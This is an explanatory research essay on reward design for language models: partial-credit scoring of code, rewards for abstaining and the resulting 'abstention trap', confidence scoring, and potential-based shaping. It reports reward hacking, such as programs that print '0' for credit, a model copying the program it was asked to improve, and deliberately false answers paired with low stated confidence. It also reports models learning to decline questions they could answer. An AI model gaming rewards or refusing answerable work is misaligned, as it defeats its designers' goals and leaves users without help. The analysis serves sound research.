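Li and colleagues attribute the cancelling updates to the pass rate itself, which can rank a program with an unworkable approach above one that needs only a small repair. One of their problems gives a grid of numbers and asks, for each position, for the remainder when the product of all the other numbers is divided by 12,345. One program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each number in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time on large grids, where the product has too many digits. Another program was closer to a full solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Training on pass rates made the model more likely to write programs like the first and less likely to write programs like the second.

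This program fits the definition of a safe option because it reliably earns 0.84 but never passes every test. Suppose the model could instead try an efficient method that passes every test when implemented correctly and earns an average of 0.2 otherwise. The efficient method would have to work more than 80% of the time to score higher on average than the slow one. Under an all-or-nothing reward, it would score higher on average with any success rate above zero.

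To find out how common such misrankings are, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed attempt on the 392 problems with the reference solution. They counted an attempt as helpful if it was close to the reference and looked easy to repair, and as harmful if it used a different main algorithm, was too slow, or relied on tricks that happened to suit the tests. Both kinds appeared in 318 problems, and in 116 of those (36.5%) the best harmful attempt passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), training would have made at least one harmful attempt more likely and at least one helpful attempt less likely.

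The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge model and its instructions. It fell to between 21.5% and 41.9% with other instructions or with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Hiding each program's pass rate from DeepSeek-R1 was enough to reduce it to 41.9%. The 36.5% figure varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4%. Both figures also depend on treating an algorithm that differs from the reference as a dead end, although some programs with different algorithms might be as easy to repair as those that follow the reference.

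### Do models come to prefer safe programs?

A reward that misranks attempts does not necessarily make a model cautious. To show that a model has become cautious, a researcher would have to count how often it chooses a method that cannot fully succeed, or measure how much its pass rate varies across repeated attempts at the same problem. Li and colleagues measured neither. The lower pass@16 they found means that full successes were spread over fewer problems. This could reflect a preference for safe methods or a general loss of variety in the model's programs.

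The programs that print "0" are more direct evidence, because their score is constant and they give up any chance of success. But *Agnostics* does not count them, and its partial credit was unusually easy to earn. In the controlled comparison, pass@1 hardly fell for two of the three models, so there was no comparable shift away from trying to solve the problems. The rule about unequal credit would predict this difference, because under a pass-rate reward, genuine attempts that fail often earn something too, while a program that ignores the problem usually earns little.

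The closest measurement of a model learning to succeed only partially comes from a task that doesn't involve code. In the two-constraint experiments of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, giving Qwen3-1.7B half credit for each constraint could lead it to learn only the easier one if it was much more likely to satisfy that one at the start. An all-or-nothing reward could then lead it to learn both.

An answer that satisfies both constraints always scores higher than one that satisfies only the easier constraint, so this looks like a search failure that partial credit caused. The paper proves, for a simplified model, that an answer with a middling reward can gain probability and delay policy-gradient training for an arbitrarily long time. But it also found that with some pairs of unequal constraints, the model quickly learned to satisfy both with half credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward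 failed.

A rising score is weak evidence of progress when a model earns partial credit. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model had to produce a specific string of characters and earned more reward the closer its output came to the target. When the model started out very unlikely to produce the target, its average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never produced the exact string. It did no better with an all-or-nothing reward, so partial credit did not reduce its successes in this case. But a designer who watched only the average reward would have thought training was going well.

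### Schemes that beat the all-or-nothing reward

Wang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Beyond Binary* (2026) that partial credit works if the designer corrects for the number of easy tests. Before any training, Qwen3-8B passed more than nine-tenths of the tests at least 80% of the time in 53% of the training problems they examined. A program can therefore raise its pass rate more easily by passing a few more easy tests than by making progress on the hard ones.

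The paper introducing VeRPO, a method for scoring code by the tests it passes, gives an example with 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. A has the higher pass rate, 82% against 50%. Making each hard test worth about four and a half times as much as an easy one still leaves A ahead, by 13.5 points to 10.85, because there are so many easy tests. VeRPO also divides each test's weight by roughly the number of tests of similar difficulty, which puts B ahead by 0.41 to 0.135.

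VeRPO combines this credit with a separate all-or-nothing reward that is slightly larger when the model succeeds in fewer tries. Qwen3-8B scored an average of 1.3 points higher across the benchmarks when trained with VeRPO to submit a single program than when trained with ordinary all-or-nothing GRPO. When it could revise its program up to three times after seeing test results, it gained an average of 3.1 points, with the largest gain, 8.8 points, on Codeforces problems. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 3.5 points on average.

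The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the method, which shows where the gain on Codeforces came from.

| Reward in training, with revisions allowed | Codeforces, pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary all-or-nothing GRPO | 31.6% |
| Pass rate alone | 29.4% |
| VeRPO without partial credit | 34.7% |
| VeRPO with plain pass rate as its partial credit | 35.8% |
| VeRPO's reweighted credit alone | 37.6% |
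| Full VeRPO | 40.4% |

The plain pass rate did worse than the all-or-nothing reward here and on two of the four other benchmarks, so *Beyond Binary* matches Li and colleagues' findings on the plain pass rate. When Wang and colleagues removed partial credit, about 3 of the 8.8 points remained, so those must come from other changes to the training method. Most of the rest depended on reweighting the tests. Giving more weight to hard tests without correcting for their number did worse than full VeRPO, which may explain why Li and colleagues saw no gain from a similar scheme.

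Combining partial credit with a bonus for passing every test also makes safe programs less appealing. Suppose a program earns its pass rate plus a bonus of 1 for full success. The slow program for the grid problem still earns 0.84, but a full solution now earns 2. If failed attempts at the efficient method average 0.2, that method scores higher on average when it works more than about 36% of the time, compared with 80% without the bonus.

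Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, provide stronger evidence for partial credit because they changed only the reward. Their partial-credit reward is the square of the fraction of tests a program passes before its first failure, so a program that first fails on the eighth of ten tests earns 0.49. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 to write programs and revise its own attempts, then tested it on two sets of problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

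| Reward in training | Older problems, pass@1 | Newer problems, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| All-or-nothing | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Linear partial credit | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Squared partial credit | 70.4% | 61.6% |

Squaring makes the score convex, so it favours risky options more than a linear score does. This may have contributed to the squared score's advantage, but Fu and colleagues did not measure risk-taking. They attribute the advantage to the smaller reward for passing only the early tests. Stopping the count at the first failure should also make it harder for a program that ignores the problem to earn credit, because it must pass the first test to earn any.

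Li and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that partial credit lowered its pass@1, so model size cannot explain why their result differs from that of *RefineRL*. A likelier explanation is that the model in *RefineRL* had less to learn from under the all-or-nothing reward. That reward barely improved it, which suggests that many groups of attempts contained no success. In the controlled comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model ended up solving about 77% of its training problems at least once under either reward, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. The two studies also differ in their training problems and in how they count passed tests, so this explanation remains untested.

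*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an artificial set of programming puzzles that it could almost never solve at first. In two-stage training, the model received credit for each test passed for a hundred updates, then switched to an all-or-nothing reward. It improved faster and more steadily than with the all-or-nothing reward alone, under which it improved slowly and sometimes got worse. Li and colleagues found that the same order of rewards made no difference.

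Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, argue for partial credit in a setting where success was even rarer. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on contest problems and rewarded it in stages: 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and the remaining 0.4 in proportion to the tests passed. They also rewarded it for avoiding insecure code. They chose the stages after finding that about a quarter of the failures in an earlier benchmark were programs that printed nothing.

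The best of Sijwali and Saha's three reinforcement-learning variants wrote valid Python for 60% of the 20 test prompts, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning. It passed at least one test on one prompt, and the other models passed none. The other two variants wrote valid Python less often than the starting model, at 15% and 25%. Sijwali and Saha describe the work as a pilot, and they did not train a model with an all-or-nothing reward for comparison. Success on one prompt out of 20 is too little evidence to show that partial credit caused the improvement.

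Their reward also favors printing "0" more than the reward in *Agnostics* does. Suppose wrong answers pass no tests and every program that crashes is valid Python, so it earns 0.2. Printing "0" then scores higher whenever p is below x, rather than only when p is below x/4. The pilot's measures would not reveal a model that did this, because a program that only prints "0" is valid Python and contains nothing insecure.

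### Larger models

All the models in these comparisons had at most 8 billion parameters, and no published study appears to have compared pass-rate and all-or-nothing rewards on a larger one. A stronger model's code crashes less and succeeds more often, which by the formula above should make honest attempts more worthwhile. Partial credit may also be less necessary for a stronger model, because more groups of attempts will contain a full success.

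More capable models can still learn easy ways to score, however. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the existing program it was supposed to improve. When none of its own programs worked, the copies were probably the only attempts that earned a reward, so the normalised advantage reinforced them strongly.

The researchers switched to QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. On tasks that required merging several operations into one faster program, the model merged only the simple ones and left the compute-heavy ones, which offered most of the possible speedup, to an existing library. The researchers then gave a reward of 0 to any program that used the library's ready-made operations.

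## What happens when a language model earns points for declining to answer?

A language model can earn partial credit for saying "I don't know." Abstaining then guarantees a middling score, while answering risks a lower score for a chance at full marks. Abstaining is the safe option, like walking to the foot of the platform, but here designers often want the caution because people may act on a false answer. They therefore have to decide how sure the model should be before it answers, then get it to answer when it is at least that sure and abstain when it isn't.

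### The threshold for answering

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and abstaining scores r. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Answering pays when this is more than r, which means when

p > (r + λ) / (1 + λ)

If we rescale the scores so that an error counts as 0 and a correct answer as 1, the right-hand side of the formula is the score for abstaining. The formula is therefore the same break-even condition as before, applied to a safe option that never earns full credit.

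If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points when the model is 80% likely to be right, but 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points when it is 70% likely.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answer when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
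| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |

A penalty for errors and a reward for abstaining can set the same threshold for answering. Taking 3 points off for each error encourages the same behaviour as giving 0.75 points for each "I don't know".

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Under the scoring rule in the first row of the table, guessing is worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text, but some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect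 the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but most tests don't reward abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked mark every answer as right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know".

Benchmarks influence which models and methods developers keep, even though they don't train models directly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, shows how this influence can work against honesty. The researchers gave four models 4,326 factual questions, first as usual and then with a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed.

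| Model | Accuracy, without and with the safeguard | Score with 1 point off per error, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it for all four if they subtracted a point for each error.

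In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with an all-or-nothing score as the reward, using NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Both models stopped abstaining. Qwen2.5-7B had abstained on 32.5% of the questions before training, and its share of wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama-3.1-8B had rarely abstained before training, and its share of wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because training also made it better at answering.

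### When the size of the penalty cancels out

The obvious remedy is to penalise errors during training. The best-known version is TruthRL, a 2025 method that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so the model is meant to answer only when its chance of being correct is above 50%. Changing the penalty would in principle change that threshold. But TruthRL uses GRPO, which normalises rewards within each group of sampled answers, and this can cancel the size of a penalty just as it cancels the size of partial credit.

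Suppose a model attempts a question 16 times, answering wrongly 12 times and abstaining 4 times. If a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0, the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is about 1.73 for an abstention and −0.58 for a wrong answer. Reducing the penalty from 1 to 0.1 divides both the average and the standard deviation by 10, so the advantages stay the same. They are the same whenever an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer.

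Pushing the model towards abstaining on this question is reasonable, since no attempt was correct. But the model uses the same weights to answer every other question, so it may become more inclined to abstain in general.

The penalty does matter in groups that also contain correct answers. With 4 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 4 abstentions, the average reward is −0.25 at a penalty of 1 and 0.2 at a penalty of 0.1. Abstaining therefore has a positive advantage at the higher penalty and a negative one at the lower, as it should for a model whose answers are right a third of the time.

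The size of the penalty for a wrong answer again stops mattering once a model almost always abstains. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider groups of responses in which one is an answer and the rest are abstentions. In a group of 16, that answer has an advantage of +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. On average, training then makes answering more likely whenever the model is right more than half the time. With a penalty of 4.5, the designer intends the model to answer only if it is right at least 82% of the time, but a model that is right 60% of the time would still learn to answer.

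### Models that stop answering

Gao and colleagues found that training with TruthRL's reward could make a model permanently stop answering. They trained on 19,200 questions with batches of 64, 128 or 256. The share of correct answers fell sharply early on at every batch size, and with batches of 64 the model was soon abstaining on every question. From then on, all advantages were zero and training stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap and attribute it to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, the most common type of group that affects how often a model abstains.

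By declining to answer, Llama-3.1-8B missed out on skill it could still have gained. Before training, it answered 38.7% of the questions correctly and 55.3% wrongly, so answering lost points on average under TruthRL's reward. After all-or-nothing training, it was right 56.3% of the time, enough to gain points under TruthRL's reward by answering every question. As in the walking example, the skill grows only with practice, but here the alternative to practicing is to say "I don't know".

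Che and colleagues studied a collapse that doesn't depend on group normalisation. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and loses 4.5 points for each wrong answer. An answer is worth 0.45 points on average on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But a model that starts by answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question, and the quickest improvement is to answer less often on easy and hard questions alike. With a penalty of 1, answering everything would gain 0.1 points per question, and the pressure to answer less would disappear.

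The gradient has the same form as in the choice between jumping and walking. If a single setting controls the probability x of answering for all questions, and p̄ is the average accuracy, it is

x(1 − x)[(1 + λ)p̄ − λ]

When the bracket is negative, x falls. As x approaches zero, so does the factor x(1 − x), and learning almost stops. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model should raise x again, but Che and colleagues prove that its effect contains the same factor, so it fades too. Meanwhile, the model's average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the model appears to be improving.

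The proof requires three conditions: answering every question must lose points on average, the model must be able to abstain, and it must use the same limited internal confidence signal across questions. If the model could adjust its willingness to answer separately for each question, it would settle close to the intended threshold.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. Each reply had to begin with one of two words, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read off the exact probability that the model would answer. They trained it with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. On 500 held-out questions that the model usually got right, its median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten updates in all three runs.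 When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1. The penalties on hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering easy ones.

A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten updates. The model kept declining to answer for about 6,000 more updates, then recovered at least partly. Its median probability of answering returned to 1, but the mean rose only to 0.65. A collapse may therefore be temporary, though few designers would train long enough to see a recovery.

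Some runs with TruthRL's reward succeeded without collapsing. Che and colleagues point out that these runs used a penalty of 1, and suggest that their training questions may have been easy enough for answering everything to gain points. In *KARL*, the models initially answered fewer than half the questions correctly, so the condition for collapse held even at that penalty. Both explanations of the collapse fit the *KARL* results, but the experiments cannot establish how much each contributed.

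### Changing the reward for abstaining

The simplest fix is to try several rewards for abstaining and keep the best. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four options plus "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong answer scored −1. The table adds the threshold each reward implies. The last two columns give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

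| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

Qwen was correct never to abstain in the first row, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. It then abstained gradually more often as the reward for abstaining rose. At the highest reward, it was right on 82% of the questions it answered and averaged about 0.50 points per question, compared with 0.30 for always abstaining.

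With a small change in the reward, Granite went from almost never abstaining to almost always abstaining. At a reward of 0.3 it abstained on every question, which lowered its average score only slightly, although it looks like the abstention trap. It averaged 0.30 points, and would have averaged about 0.32 if it had behaved as it did at a reward of 0. For a weak model with a high threshold, always abstaining is close to the best policy, even though it makes the model useless. These percentages come from about 100 test questions, so small differences between them mean little.

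Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach abstention, because it can only strengthen replies that the model produces. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training and never afterwards. Jha and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning, on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this prepared model abstained on 39% of the problems, got 35% right and 26% wrong, while the unprepared version got 66% right and 34% wrong. The preparation therefore reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points but correct answers by 31. With −0.5 for abstaining, the reward used for the prepared model, the unprepared version scores 0.32 per problem and the prepared one about −0.11.

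Gao and colleagues made the reward depend on the question instead. If any attempt in the group is correct, a correct answer earns 1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns 1 and an error earns −1. They trained in two stages to keep the model out of the trap. In the first, half the questions used an all-or-nothing reward, which rewards abstentions no more than errors. In the second, all questions used the new reward. When they used only the all-or-nothing reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, for the same reason as Granite on mathematics.

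The next table gives results on NaturalQuestions. The last column applies TruthRL's reward to all the models.

| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
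| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

KARL kept more correct answers with both models and did better on the researchers' own reliability measure. Whether it is an improvement depends on the penalty for errors. With a penalty of 1 point per error, KARL scores slightly higher with Llama and lower with Qwen. With a penalty of 3 points, it scores lower with both, although neither method was designed for that penalty.

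KARL's reward also gives the designer no way to set the threshold for abstaining. Suppose the model gets a question right one time in ten, and a group contains eight of its answers. At least one answer will be correct in 57% of such groups, and in those groups the reward discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly. A model that gives medical advice should probably decline such a question every time.

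Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep TruthRL's reward and adjust the advantage afterwards. They add

1 − 2p̂

to the advantage of every abstention, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the attempts that did answer. The adjustment is +1 if all of these were wrong, 0 if half were right and −1 if all were right, so the threshold remains 50%. They first tried changing the reward itself, but on hard questions this raised the group's average and so lowered the advantage of the rare correct answers. Accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

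The gains from the adjustment were small at best. Pan and colleagues measured how well a Llama model's abstentions matched the questions that called for them, and the adjusted version beat TruthRL's on 17 of 31 sets of questions. If each comparison were a coin toss, a result at least that good would occur more than a third of the time. Accuracy was unchanged. Each figure comes from a single training run.

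The adjustment also does not fix the abstention trap. In the group with 12 wrong answers and 4 abstentions, it raises the advantage of abstaining from 1.73 to 2.73. Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 updates on 656 questions, so their results provide little evidence about whether a longer run would avoid the trap.

### Scoring a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training, so that the model has to answer every question and report how likely its answer is to be right. The designer sets a confidence threshold only when the model is deployed, and the system withholds any answer whose reported confidence falls below it.

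This works only if the score makes honest reports pay. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring a stated probability that gives the highest expected score to someone who states what they believe. If every other report does worse, the rule is strictly proper. The Brier score is the standard example. In the form that Che and colleagues use, a report of c scores

1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A report of 70% then scores 0.79 on average, a report of 50% scores 0.75 and a report of 100% scores 0.70. If the rule used plain distance instead of its square, a report of 100% would average 0.70 and an honest one only 0.58, so the model would learn to exaggerate. As with the forecasts discussed earlier, squared error favours the mean, and the mean of a string of 0s and 1s is the probability of a 1.

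A Brier score alone gives a model as much credit for accurately reporting that its answer is wrong as for accurately reporting that it is right. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.79 points if it reports 30% confidence, but it can get 1 point by giving an answer it knows is false and reporting 0%. The designer therefore has to add a reward for being correct. If a correct answer earns 2 extra points, the honest attempt averages 1.39 points, while the deliberate error still gets 1.

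*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had already reported that training models on a combination of correctness and the Brier score improved both accuracy and calibration. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Che and colleagues explain why this training should avoid collapse. A model that abstains produces nothing to learn from, but a model that reports low confidence still answers, and training on the score raises that confidence if it was too low.

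In simulations with a penalty of 4.5 and a strong internal signal of confidence, the best possible policy answered 47% of questions and averaged 0.199 points. Training on confidence reports reached an average of 0.194, while training with abstention as an action produced a policy that answered nothing. Qwen2.5-1.5B had also stopped answering when trained on one mixture of questions. On the same mixture, training on confidence reports raised the share of questions it would answer from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The one run with the larger model ended with 98% of questions answered and 94% accuracy.

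In these experiments, a small added component produced the confidence estimate by reading the model's internal state. Che and colleagues did not test whether a model would learn to write an equally good estimate in its reply, which is what most users would see.

### Do models follow a threshold stated in the prompt?

If a model could read the scoring rule and act on it, one model would serve every purpose. Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests should state their scoring in each question, for example that an error loses 3 points and that the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. (Their 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) In 2026 they tried this on the four models from the safeguard experiment. All four abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which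 is worse than if they had abstained every time.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four smaller open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should also have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

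A model that thought nearly all its answers were less than 50% likely to be right would also abstain at a constant high rate. But low confidence cannot explain why the rate drops without the extra line, or why decisions on individual questions are inconsistent. In that format, models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one for 13.5% of questions on average, and for 40% in the worst case.

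Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they didn't have to judge this themselves. A model told that the chance is 80% should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. In a smaller trial, two of the larger models scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this test, but they barely changed how often they abstained on real questions.

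Training on stated thresholds helped only partly. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at the more lenient 30%, which it had not seen in training. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, it went back to answering 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%. It had apparently learned to abstain in response to a particular wording.

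Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, included the requested threshold in the reward. For a threshold τ, a correct answer earned 1 − τ, an error −τ and an abstention 0, so answering has a positive expected reward exactly when the chance of being right is above τ. They trained Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested it at 65% and 85%. They compared four variants of reinforcement learning, with three runs of each, and found no consistent gain from larger groups, from training on each question at several thresholds, or from making the reward depend on the threshold. Each run used only 504 questions, so larger training runs might give a clearer result.

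Leaving the model alone and training a separate selector to judge its answers worked better. The selector was trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, and the system showed an answer only if the selector's estimate that it was right exceeded the threshold. The comparison was a filter that used the original model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, adjusted to match how often it was right. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the system answered 30.9% of questions with the selector and 20.2% with the filter. The error rate among those answers was 14.5% with the selector and 23.0% with the filter.

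A threshold applied outside the model guarantees that a stricter setting never produces more answers, but the estimates behind it can still be wrong, especially for unfamiliar questions. Terven and colleagues trained their selector on TriviaQA, and it scored lower on NQ-Open, a different question set, than a system that always abstains. Moon found the same weakness when adjusting models' estimates on TriviaQA and applying them to PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of the PopQA questions and would have scored higher by answering none.

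## How can a score reward progress without making agents too cautious?

A designer can reward an agent for each step towards the goal and subtract those rewards when the attempt ends, so that stopping close to the goal earns nothing. Designers also drop partial credit once agents can succeed without it, or score several attempts by the best one. When the safe option is to decline a question, they can score the agent's stated confidence instead of rewarding it for declining.

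### Paying for progress and taking it back

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state of the task a number Φ, called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. Each time the agent moves from one state to the next, it receives an extra reward of

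γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

where γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Without discounting, γ is 1, and the agent gains a point for each point of potential it climbs and loses a point for each one it drops. This method is called potential-based shaping.

Suppose the designer of the platform game sets the potential to 0 at the start, 0.2 halfway to the platform and 0.4 at its foot. Once the attempt ends, the potential is 0 wherever the agent is standing. Landing on the platform still scores 1, and there is no discounting.

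| Attempt | Extra rewards on the way | Extra reward at the end | Total score | Score if the agent keeps 0.4 for ending at the foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the foot | +0.2, +0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Jump from halfway and land | +0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Jump from halfway and miss | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The walker earns points for each step but loses them all when the attempt ends. If three jumps in ten land, jumping averages 0.3 points and walking averages 0, the same as under an all-or-nothing score. In the last column, which follows the game's original rule, the walker keeps its 0.4 points, so walking scores higher than jumping.

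To prove that shaping never changes the best policy, add up the extra rewards over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁ and so on to s_N. Grześ (2017) does this in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* and gets

total with shaping = total without shaping + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent gains the potential of each state between the first and the last when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves, so these terms cancel. The last state's potential is set to 0, which leaves only Φ(s₀), and the agent cannot influence that because it has not yet acted. Shaping therefore changes every policy's average score by the same amount. The best policy stays the best, and a policy that is nearly the best with shaping is also nearly the best without it.

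The formula also shows why letting an agent keep partial credit can make it too cautious. If the last state has a potential above 0, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) rewards the agent for ending the attempt there. For the walker, this reward is 0.4 points, the same partial credit that made walking score higher.

Grześ describes an example with two exits. The first gives 100 points and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no points and has a potential of 1,000. If γ is above about 0.10, the agent scores more by taking the second exit. Omitting the extra reward on the last step, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, does not solve the problem. In the platform game, the walker would then gain 0.2 twice and never lose it. The potential also has to be 0 when a time limit ends an attempt, even if the agent passes through the same state partway through other attempts.

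The extra reward must also include the discount factor. If the agent discounts later rewards with a γ of 0.9 but the extra reward is the plain difference in potential, the walker gains 0.2 and then 0.18 on the way and loses only 0.324 at the end, so a near miss gives it a net gain of 0.056 points.

With several agents, a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can make them settle on a failure. In one of Grześ's examples, the first agent can take a route that always gives 9 points. On the other route, the two agents get 10 points if their next actions match and lose 10 if they don't. A large enough potential on the mismatched ending creates a stable set of strategies that always ends there. Without discounting, a potential above 20 is enough, because the mismatch then scores more than the match.

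Potential-based shaping also stops an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 for reaching its goal. If each move in the right direction adds 3 points, a move forward gains 2 and a move back loses 1. The bicycle can then gain 1 point per round trip forever, which scores more than reaching the goal. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route, moving back also loses the 3 extra points, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the extra points. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which a simulated bicycle got rewards for driving towards its goal and no penalty for driving away, so it drove in circles around its starting point.

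Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other kind of addition is safe in every task. A designer who knows the task can still use other kinds. In the platform game, for example, an agent could keep 0.2 points for ending at the foot, and walking would still be the worse option because the break-even credit is 0.3. The advantage of shaping is that the designer doesn't need to know the success rates.

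If a near miss has real value, as when a drone leaves a parcel at the front desk, the designer should include that value in the original score. Shaping will then preserve that value and cancel only the extra rewards.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof is about which policy scores highest, and says nothing about whether training finds that policy or how long it takes.

Shaping doesn't help some training methods at all. GRPO compares attempts that start from the same state. When it uses one total reward per attempt, shaping changes all the totals in a group by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes that change. If a group contains two missed jumps and two walks, all four attempts still total 0, and the model learns nothing from them. An evolutionary algorithm that selects on the total has the same problem when no agent in the population has ever succeeded.

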